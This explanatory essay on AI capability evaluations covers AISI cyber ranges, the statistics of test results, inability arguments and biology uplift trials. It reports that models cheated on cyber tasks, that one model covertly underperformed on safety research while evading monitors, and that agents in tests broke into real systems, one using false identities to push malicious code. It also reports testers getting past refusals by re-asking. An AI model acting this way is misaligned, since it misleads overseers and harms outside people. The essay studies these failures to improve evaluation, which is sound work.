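A capability evaluation starts from an outcome people fear, such as a gang taking over a company's network and demanding a ransom. Testers work out which tasks the gang would have to complete: mapping the network, collecting passwords, moving from one machine to the next and taking control of the servers that manage the rest of the network. They then write test problems that require the same skills, run the model on them and turn the results into a score. Finally, somebody judges what the score implies about the gang.

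Even a perfect score can lead to the wrong judgment if the testers left out a task or wrote items that are too easy. Testers can reduce this risk by simulating a large part of the threat from end to end. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this a threat simulation. For a biological weapon, novices might work through a simulation of the core steps, some with a model's help and some without.

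The simplest cyber tests are *capture-the-flag* challenges. The tester hides a string of characters, the flag, on a vulnerable server, and the model passes if it returns the string. A computer can grade thousands of these. But Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained why the institute had started to outgrow them. Most use only Linux servers, on a small network where every machine can reach every other. They contain few false leads and rarely include the monitoring that a real intruder has to avoid. People who write puzzles for human players also leave out searching a large network because it is tedious, but Ghanem thinks many of the important bottlenecks are probably in that search.

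AISI therefore built *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to chain many steps together.

### Thirty-two steps

One of these ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines in four sections. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from initial scouting to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The model works alone and starts with access to the network. It can use up to 100 million *tokens*, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, on each attempt.

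AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to finish the range. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and for a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. The last column of the table covers "Cooling Tower", a second range that imitates an industrial control system.

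| Model | Complete attacks on "The Last Ones" | Average steps, out of 32 | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 22 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not given | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | Not given | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. AISI at first credited GPT-5.5 with two complete attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, but a difference of one success means very little. Even the rise from three to six could be luck. If both versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of their nine combined successes about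 18% of the time. The newer version's success on "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, is better evidence that it had improved.

The average can also mislead. Mythos Preview's ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total, and the three complete attacks account for 96 of those. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, not far beyond Opus 4.6. A reader who saw only the averages might think that Mythos Preview usually came close to finishing.

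Neither network had staff defending it, and a model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. In the terms used earlier, the capability was *demonstrated*, and an attacker who could try repeatedly might even find it dependable. The test could not have shown that it was *effective*, because there was no opponent who could adapt to the attack.

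### Why a failure proves less than a success

A single success shows that an AI system has a capability, at least under the conditions of the test, provided the system didn't use a leaked answer or a shortcut. Showing that a system lacks a capability is harder, because a failure can have several explanations even when the test is sound.

In the "Cooling Tower" test, for example, the April version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came before the industrial systems. AISI therefore warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. Reassuring a power company on the basis of that failure would have proved wrong within about a month.

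Chance alone can explain a short run of failures. A model with a 26% chance of success on each attempt would still fail ten times in a row about one time in twenty. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1%, testers need about 300 failures in a row. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full attempt on the range with Opus 4.6 at about $85, so 300 attempts would cost about $25,000. A government can afford that for one model and one range, but the cost grows with every new model, prompt and set of tools.

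A test can also underestimate a model if the testers stop it too early. *More compute, more capability*, from AISI, reports that no model it tested could finish the long cyber task "The Last Ones" on fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test with a limit of 10 million would have found that none of them could do it. On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, the leading models with a limit of 2.5 million tokens could complete tasks that take an expert about two hours 80% of the time. With a limit of 50 million, they could do the same for tasks that take about 14 hours. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the token limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Real attackers set their own limits, and some have more money to spend than the testers.

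Other failures have nothing to do with skill at the task. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a review of 6,390 records of test runs, reports refusals and faults in the use of tools. A refusal may not stop an attacker. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, declined some of AISI's cyber tasks, but testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

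A model may also perform below its ability. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this (*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*).

A failed test is still evidence that a system can't do a task, and the harder the testers tried, the stronger that evidence is. It is fairly strong if they have raised the computing budget until the success rate stopped climbing, made hundreds of attempts, read the records and varied the tools. More computing power doesn't always help. On a set of health questions, every model AISI tested stopped improving within AISI's usual budget. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", below which testers can learn little about a model from a failure.

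### The inability argument

A developer that wants to release a model may argue that the model is safe because it can't do the dangerous thing. AISI published a template for such "inability" arguments about cyberattacks in November 2024. In outline, an inability argument runs like this:

1. To cause the feared harm, an attacker would need the model to have a certain capability.
2. Any model with that capability would pass a certain test.
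3. The testers got the model to perform about as well as any attacker could.
4. The model failed the test.
5. So attackers can't use the model to cause the harm.

The third premise is usually the weakest. It covers everyone who will ever use the model, including people with more money than the testers and people with tools that don't exist yet. If the developer publishes the weights, attackers can also retrain the model for as long as they like. The first premise can fail too, if the testers missed a way to cause the harm.

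Testers can make a failed test stronger evidence that a model can't carry out a real attack by choosing a test much easier than the attack. A model that can't solve a beginner's puzzle won't take over a network, even if clumsy testing understated its ability. This worked well enough when the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks, which is how AISI describes the models of two years earlier. But it fails once models pass the easy tests. Mythos became the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used set of cyber challenges, according to the Frontier Model Forum. On the six longest tasks in AISI's own suite, which take experts eight hours or more, Mythos Preview succeeded every time, even with a low token limit.

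The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI justify releasing models partly by citing upper limits on the risk. A test that a model passes can't set an upper limit. The essay suggests moving to problems that nobody has solved, since at least there is no existing answer to copy.

Passing an easy test doesn't show that a model is dangerous. Every capable attacker could solve a beginner's puzzle, but so could many people who couldn't attack anything. A pass only means that the developer needs a harder test or a different argument. It is also a mistake to treat a failure as proof that the model is safe.

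### When a pass misleads

A model may have memorized the answers to public capture-the-flag challenges, since competitors publish their solutions and developers train models on much of the internet. Ghanem gives this as a drawback of using public challenges, though hundreds of people have already tried them, which shows how hard they are. AISI commissions its own challenges, but then has to pay people to attempt them to gauge their difficulty.

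Developers can also tune a model to a test without leaking any answers. If they train it on thousands of similar puzzles, its score may rise faster than its ability on other tasks. Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that models reach the top of the scale. They recommend tests that change monthly and questions that testers keep secret.

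A model can also reach the goal by breaking the rules, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the software that runs the test. AISI calls this cheating, without implying that the model intends to deceive. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested tried to cheat on some cyber tasks without being prompted to. They did so in between 7.8% of runs (Mythos Preview) and 14.1% (GPT-5.4), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When asked afterward, the models called the behavior wrong less than half the time, so asking them could not replace checking.

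AISI has people read the records of its published evaluations, and to its knowledge none of the reported successes came from cheating. Reading the records takes time that testers don't always have before a release. Cheating seriously affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Still, cheating can be evidence of a different capability. If a model steals the flag by breaking into the testers' own computers instead of solving the puzzle, it shows that it can break into a computer.

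Even an honest pass establishes little if the test is a poor match for the task, as when a cyber range has no defenders. Similarly, passing tests of single skills may not show that a model can combine them. *CyScenarioBench*, from the AI security testing company Irregular, reports that models often do well at writing code or analyzing a network but fail when they must carry out such tasks in sequence or recover from their own errors.

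A test can also be harder than a real attack. A gang could have a person take over whenever the model got stuck, which AISI's ranges don't allow. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model saving time and money by building on progress a different model had made in the same system. RAND recommends adding active defenders to the tests, and AISI is building ranges that have them.

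Small choices about method also affect results. AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level cyber tasks. In a later comparison, on what Digital Watch calls the advanced suite, Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%. Mythos Preview looks better than GPT-5.5 if one uses the April figure and worse if one uses the later one. A gap of about three percentage points is too small to base a ministerial decision on.

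### At its best and every time

Most scores describe what a model can do on a good attempt, or on an average one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models get easy questions right every time. The Google researchers wrote questions that most people can answer in a minute or so, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped 544 of these into 136 families of four, and the questions in each family test the same skill with different details.

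Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From the results, Kelly and colleagues calculated two figures for each family of four questions, based on four attempts at each question. The *ceiling* is the chance that at least one of the 16 answers is right, and the *floor* is the chance that all 16 are.

| Model | Right on a single try | Ceiling | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
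| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% |

The models have nearly identical ceilings, but the best floor in the table is more than three times as good as the worst.

If errors fell at random, a model that was right 91.2% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 23% of the time. Opus 5.5 did so 63% of the time, because its errors are concentrated in particular questions. This helps a user who can find those questions in advance, but the test also shows that finding them is difficult. When a model failed one question in a family, it was only slightly more likely than chance to fail the others. Someone who checks a system on one picture therefore can't be confident about how it will do on a slightly different one.

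The floor makes the models look worse than they would in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in their trial group had failed. They also counted refusals as errors, which lowered Opus 5.5's score by about four percentage points. The human raters, who were not asked to answer each question 16 times, answered 91% of the original questions in the final set correctly. That is below the best models' score on a single try, even though the researchers had dropped every question that fewer than three of four raters solved.

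As in the power company example, an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed cares mostly about the ceiling, but one who will lose access after a mistake needs a high floor. A military planner also needs a high floor. For example, a system that picks out enemy launchers for a surprise attack has to identify all of them correctly the first time, because the attack can't be repeated.

But a military planner who wants to know what an enemy's AI might do should look at the best performance it is capable of, because the enemy will choose when to use it. Analysts often quote a benchmark score in both kinds of argument without saying whether it measures the system's best performance.

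### Training compute as a stand-in

Good tests are slow and expensive, which is one reason governments use training compute as a proxy. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, singled out models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations.

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that this confuses a model's size with its danger. The order was meant to prevent harms such as biological and cyber attacks, but its threshold measured only what went into a model. They note that Ukraine's military uses small models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth as many as even the smallest language models. These run on hardware about one-fourteenth as powerful as a leading data center chip. They also cite Zhousidun, an image dataset of Chinese origin for training a program to find the radars and missile parts on American and allied destroyers.

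These examples show that a model below the threshold may still be a weapon. They are weaker evidence that the threshold failed at its intended purpose, which was to identify general-purpose models that might help someone build a biological weapon or attack a network. A set of training images also doesn't show that a program trained on them can find a destroyer's radar in bad weather when the crew is trying to hide it.

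Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less, as reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of the models below 10²⁶ were among the most capable in the world. The figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), which raises concerns about what this means for treaties that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. A commenter there replies that "most" leaves room for the very largest Claude models to exceed the threshold. Even so, an official who had assumed that every model below 10²⁶ was behind the frontier would have been wrong.

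A fixed computing threshold also becomes a worse guide to a model's capability as training methods improve. If developers learn each year to train an equally good model with a third of the computing power, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 10²⁵ in two years and will fall below the threshold.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a different proxy, *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text after its first stage of training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, his counterpart at OpenAI, that laboratories set common limits based partly on this loss. People often convert pretraining loss to *perplexity*. A perplexity of eight means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

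Loss tracks ability more closely than compute does, because it falls when developers find better methods as well as when they buy more chips. But Kaplan points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore perform very differently on "The Last Ones".

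Neither proxy reflects how much computing power people use when they run the model, and that amount made a large difference in AISI's cyber tests. Training compute does have one advantage over every test, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before there is a model to test. That makes it a reasonable way to choose which models to examine first, but it can't replace examining them.

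### Shown by accident

In the summer of 2026, cyber tests unintentionally showed what several AI models could do outside a simulation. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between late July and early September in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cyber tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the internet.

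AISI discovered its own incident on July 28, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had acted against real people and organizations 19 times, in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the person in charge to accept it.

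AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, so these agents hadn't escaped from anything. In some runs, faulty instructions also led them to believe that the exercise had no permitted solution, though some agents behaved the same way when it had one. AISI found no resulting harm.

The break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere show that models can get into systems that testers hadn't built to be vulnerable, which the ranges couldn't show. But because the break-ins were accidents, they are a poor measure of capability. Nobody chose the targets to be typical, and nobody knows how many better-defended systems would have kept the same models out. In the AISI case, the person whom the agent tried to deceive stopped the attack by spotting the malicious code and rejecting it, although AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases.

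Evaluators start from a list of outcomes they fear, so they don't test for outcomes nobody has listed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that staff who used a new long-running model for ordinary work inside the company saw kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on those failures.

AISI now plans to restrict internet access during its cyber exercises and to monitor them as they run. These measures will protect outsiders, but restricting access may make the exercises less realistic, since a real attacker can use the whole internet. AISI hopes to keep most of the realism by controlling which connections a model can make.

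## Do people with AI do better than people without it?

AISI's cyber agents attack networks without human help, but a person would have to do the laboratory work in the biological attacks that governments fear most. Testing a model alone reveals little about how much it would help that person, because much of the information it can provide is already public. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports that instructions for making biological threats, and tips for fixing problems, were already easy to find online. A model that repeats them adds very little, even if the conversation looks alarming.

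Threat assessments often depend on uplift, the improvement over what people could do without AI. Even a large uplift may pose little danger if very few people could succeed otherwise. If one would-be attacker in a million could succeed with the internet alone, an AI that tripled their chances would still leave nearly all of them failing. But if one in ten could already succeed, tripling their chances would let three in ten succeed, which would be a disaster.

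### A bomb from the open literature

In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory tested whether a country with no access to nuclear secrets could design a bomb. It named the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to build one. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, describes how the laboratory hired two young physicists with doctorates and gave them computer support but only public information. A third physicist also took part. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Just Declassified Cold War-Era Docs About DIY Nukes* adds that the organizers planned to stop after a year but let the work run for three, and that the physicists worked on it part-time.

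After about three person-years, the participants had a design for a plutonium weapon. According to the National Security Archive (2003), they later learned that it would have exploded with the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The laboratory concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon. The Nuclear Museum is more cautious because censors have blacked out so much of the report that outsiders cannot tell whether the design succeeded.

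Even if it did, the conclusion was broader than what the experiment tested. The organizers had excluded engineering and fabrication, so nobody had to obtain plutonium or machine any parts. Designing a bomb is a different capability from building one, and the biology trials of the 2020s have the same gap between work on paper and work in the physical world.

The experiment needed no comparison group because one success was enough to show that secrecy did not prevent a competent design. But without one, it could not have shown how much faster the physicists would have worked with classified documents. Measuring uplift from AI requires that kind of comparison, between people who have AI and people who don't.

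### What a fair comparison requires

To measure uplift, researchers usually assign people at random to work with or without AI. If participants could choose, the more able ones might pick AI and make it look more helpful than it is. The comparison group also needs the resources an attacker would ordinarily have. If that group had no internet access, researchers would credit the chatbot with help that a search engine could also provide.

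The participants should resemble the people the assessment is about. Researchers can learn little about a state weapons program from a trial with undergraduates, or about a lone extremist from a trial with virologists. The task should also resemble the real one as closely as safety allows, which in biology means a written plan or a harmless substitute.

Researchers also have to choose the main outcome before they see any results. If they make 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false finding, they have a 64% chance of at least one. They need enough participants, especially enough who succeed. They also need to use current models, which is difficult because a careful trial can easily take a year to organize, run and publish. None of the trials below meets all of these conditions.

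### Three trials of written plans

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 12 teams of three researchers played attackers, such as a doomsday cult, in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two had both the internet and a language model from the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan. Eight experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

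Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. No plan was good enough to act on. The p-value for the gap was 0.64, which means that if the models had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. But there were only 12 teams, and the published scores give a wide 95% confidence interval for the effect of having a model, from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. An improvement of 0.8 points would be more than a fifth of the average score without a model.

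Who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model. Mouton and colleagues added three more teams, all with a model. Two of them knew little about biology or language models, and they scored lowest and third lowest of the 15. The third, whose members were skilled at getting around a model's safeguards, scored highest, but mainly by reading scientific papers. One of the two models in the trial refused so many questions that its users went back to Google. The trial tested public chatbots with their safeguards on, which reasonably represents what a terrorist could use in 2023 but not what someone who had stolen a model's weights could use.

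OpenAI published a larger trial the same month, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone answered questions on five stages of creating a biological threat, and graders scored the answers without knowing who had used the model. GPT-4 added 0.88 points out of ten to the biologists' accuracy scores and 0.25 to the students'. The biologists had a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions and the students had the ordinary one, so refusals may explain some of the difference.

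OpenAI reported that the gains were not statistically significant, but according to a footnote, the difference in accuracy would have been significant if the company had tested only total accuracy. It compared several measures, tasks and groups, so it required stronger evidence for each comparison to avoid false findings. That is good practice in most of science, but it makes real effects easier to miss, and OpenAI pointed out that a missed danger could do far more harm than a false alarm. Naming one main outcome beforehand would have avoided much of this trade-off. Walsh (2024) argued that neither study was conclusive and that researchers should use both to design better ones.

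The result changed with the models of 2025. In May, Anthropic reported a trial in its safety report on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the models had no safeguards. The average score was 25% (±13 percentage points) for people with only the internet, 42% for people with Sonnet 4, and 63% (±13 points) for people with Opus 4.

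Participants with Opus 4 therefore scored about 2.5 times as high as the comparison group. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. With groups this small, 2.5 is hard to distinguish from 2.8. If the comparison group had scored 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been almost 2.9. The ratio could not have reached 5, because even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high as the comparison group's. Although every participant made at least one critical mistake, Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out a dangerous level of help, and released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution.

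Few other companies had anything comparable. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial for Anthropic and none for the six other developers it reviewed, evidently not counting OpenAI's older trial.

Officials have since relied on such results. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote much stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had AI. The description is accurate, but a hurried reader could easily think these people had come closer to having a weapon.

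### Eight weeks in a laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. METR (2026) recounts that it was still unclear whether a novice could use such help to do laboratory work. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the first attempt to find out, a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures. The company saw no sign of uplift.

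*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked for eight weeks on five tasks that modeled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of the time, without safety filters, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had a goal for each task and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

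The researchers registered the main outcome, completing three core tasks, before the participants started. They later lowered the pass mark for one task, but before learning who had been in which group.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Completed cell culture, everyone | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
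| Completed cell culture, regular attenders | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 1.28 | 0.025 |

On the main outcome, the group with AI did slightly worse. A confidence interval shows how little this means. The ratio of the success rates is (4/77) ÷ (5/76), or 0.79. The usual method works with the natural logarithm of the ratio, which is −0.24 and has a standard error of

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.65

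A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from −1.51 to 1.04. Converting these limits back from logarithms gives ratios of 0.22 and 2.83. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small numbers and got an interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times the rate without AI. If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, the top of the interval corresponds to about 17% succeeding with AI.

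Nearly all of the standard error comes from the terms 1/4 and 1/5, where 4 and 5 are the numbers of people who succeeded in the two groups. A trial of 153 people can therefore be uninformative if only nine of them finish. If two more people in the AI group had completed the tasks, the ratio would have been 1.18, and the headline might have been that AI helps. With ten times as many participants and the same success rates, the interval would have narrowed to about 0.5 to 1.2.

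Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed, and outside forecasters also overestimated how many would succeed. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference even if AI had doubled the odds of success. Citing it as proof that AI doesn't help novices is the same mistake as taking a model's failure on one test as proof that the model is safe.

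Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of some benefit was about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the registered outcome. Still, it suggests that mid-2025 models are unlikely to multiply novices' success rate on a typical task by much more than 2.6.

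The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than being ahead in 21 of 22 independent tests, because a group that gets ahead early in a task tends to stay ahead at later steps.

The cell culture result is the best evidence of a real benefit, but it is significant at the 5% level only among people who attended regularly. Excluding the others could have biased the comparison if AI affected who dropped out, but the two groups lost almost the same number of people, 13 and 12. Because the researchers compared four tasks, a strict correction would require a p-value below 0.0125.

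### Why a quiz, a plan and a laboratory disagree

A second trial published in the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. With AI, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

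The difference between the two trials comes more from their tasks than from their models, since both used models from mid-2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. Someone answering a question can copy what the model says, and Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. Their trial therefore mostly measured what the models knew, minus whatever the novices lost in passing it on.

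Participants in the laboratory also had to recognize a bad answer before wasting a week on it. Hong and colleagues found that models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for one task. The AI group sent in its first requests for materials sooner than the other group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often.

A written plan falls between an exam and an experiment, and its score can mislead in both directions. Suppose a plan has ten essential steps and the score is the chance of getting each one right. People who score 25%, like Anthropic's comparison group, would get all ten right about once in a million attempts. People who score 63% would do so about once in a hundred. The score is only 2.5 times higher, but the chance of a complete plan is about ten thousand times higher, and 99 out of 100 plans would still fail. Real steps are not independent and a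 rubric score is not a probability, so these numbers are not a forecast, but they show why a score 2.5 times higher doesn't mean 2.5 times as many attacks.

Differences between the planning trials are harder to explain. Anthropic says its result differed from RAND's because its models were better, and that probably explains much of the difference. But Anthropic also used different tasks and graders, and removed the safeguards that had frustrated RAND's teams. Nobody has rerun the RAND trial with newer models and everything else unchanged.

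### How much depends on skilled hands

Biologists often say that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, skill that is hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. If a lack of tacit knowledge is what stops novices, a chatbot will not help them much, however well it does on exams. The laboratory trial offers some support for this, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Perhaps this was because videos can show techniques that are hard to convey in text.

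Other results suggest that the barrier is lower than many experts think. Everyone in Anthropic's pilot did surprisingly well, including people with only the internet, though the procedures were simple. In the larger trial, more than half of the internet group managed cell culture, which was expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn its techniques from a mentor. Five people in that group completed all three core tasks without AI or a teacher. Molecular cloning was one of the tasks that most participants failed, and the models' mistakes there were factual. Better models might correct those mistakes without any improvement in participants' manual skills.

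The trial was also easier than an attacker's task would be. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, and they worked on separate tasks that they didn't have to combine into one project. A novice who succeeded at all of them would still be some way from making a virus alone. However, OpenAI's researchers note that wider access to *cloud labs*, which carry out experiments to order, could change the risk considerably. If a cloud lab's robots did the handling, trials of written plans would be a better guide to the risk than they are now.

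Together, the trials suggest that a lack of practical skill slows novices down and stops many of them, but not all. The effect also depends on the task, so a single estimate for "laboratory biology" is not very useful.

### When the user is already a biologist

*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI will make experts dangerous before it makes novices dangerous, so trials should concentrate on realistic attackers. The point about timing is strong, because someone who can already do the laboratory work needs help only with the parts they don't know and is more likely to notice when the model is wrong. But there are far more novices than virologists, so even a small uplift could matter if it gave some novices a realistic chance of success.

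In 2026 Anthropic tested its Mythos Preview model with biologists who had doctorates but no expertise in weapons. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the company's safety report, says that protocols written with Mythos Preview contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The older Opus model had a lower average than the newer one, which suggests that chance or differences between participants affected these averages considerably. *CB Threat Models*, from the same notes, reports that in a second trial, about a catastrophic scenario, graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by AI help and credible to carry out.

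Two months later Anthropic said it thought its next model, Mythos 5, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if it had no safeguards. The company still judged that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. An outside *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, about a later version, urged Anthropic to run larger trials with people. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial that involved experts or a 2026 model, so the best evidence about hands-on work concerns people with little training and models that are now more than a year old.

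### A virus that AI could not design, and then did

Besides chatbots, specialized AI tools might help someone make a biological weapon. These tools are trained on biological data, and researchers use them to predict the shape of proteins or design new ones. In March 2025 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, assessed what such tools added to the risk. Its report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), gave a separate answer for each use, so readers can tell which findings later work has made out of date.

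In September 2025, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* reported that AI had designed complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. *Science* published the journal version, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026), the following August. The researchers used genome language models, which learn from DNA sequences much as chatbots learn from text, and took a well-known phage, ΦX174, as their template. In laboratory tests, 16 of the phages worked. Designing a working genome is difficult because a single mutation can disable even a very simple one.

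| What the National Academies found in March 2025 | After the bacteriophage result |
|---|---|
| AI tools can design simple molecules such as toxins, but the threat would probably be local | Still stands |
| AI tools have only a limited ability to make existing pathogens more virulent | Still stands |
| No available AI tool can design a virus from scratch | Overtaken, for a small virus of bacteria and with a known virus as template |
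| Making and testing a design remains a major bottleneck | Still stands |

"Still stands" here means only that the phages don't contradict the finding. The committee also wrote that current tools could not design a self-replicating organism such as a virus, and that it knew of no data suitable for training a tool to do so. Within six months an AI had designed viruses that could replicate. Somebody could still defend even the third finding, because it defined design from scratch as working without an existing example, and King and colleagues had one, ΦX174. But the model did more than make small edits to that template, since one of the viruses packs its DNA with a protein only distantly related to the template's.

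The second finding still holds because designing a working virus is a different problem from predicting its effects on people. The National Academies explained that how severe a disease is and how easily it spreads depend on many interactions between a virus and its host. To predict severity and spread, a model would need to learn from data that link them to genetic sequences. Such data are scarce even for the virus that causes COVID-19, although scientists have collected more than 15 million of its sequences. The phages infect bacteria, so they are not evidence that AI can overcome this shortage.

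King and colleagues had to make their designs and test them in a laboratory, like everyone else. The models produced promising candidates, but only experiments could show which would work.

The committee had recommended an if-then strategy, in which officials watch for particular advances and respond when they appear. For example, if AI models could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", officials should assess the risk that someone would use the models to develop a weapon. Sixteen working phages come close to meeting that condition, though "predictably" is debatable because the researchers had to test the designs to learn which ones worked.

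## What can be said about capabilities that do not exist yet?

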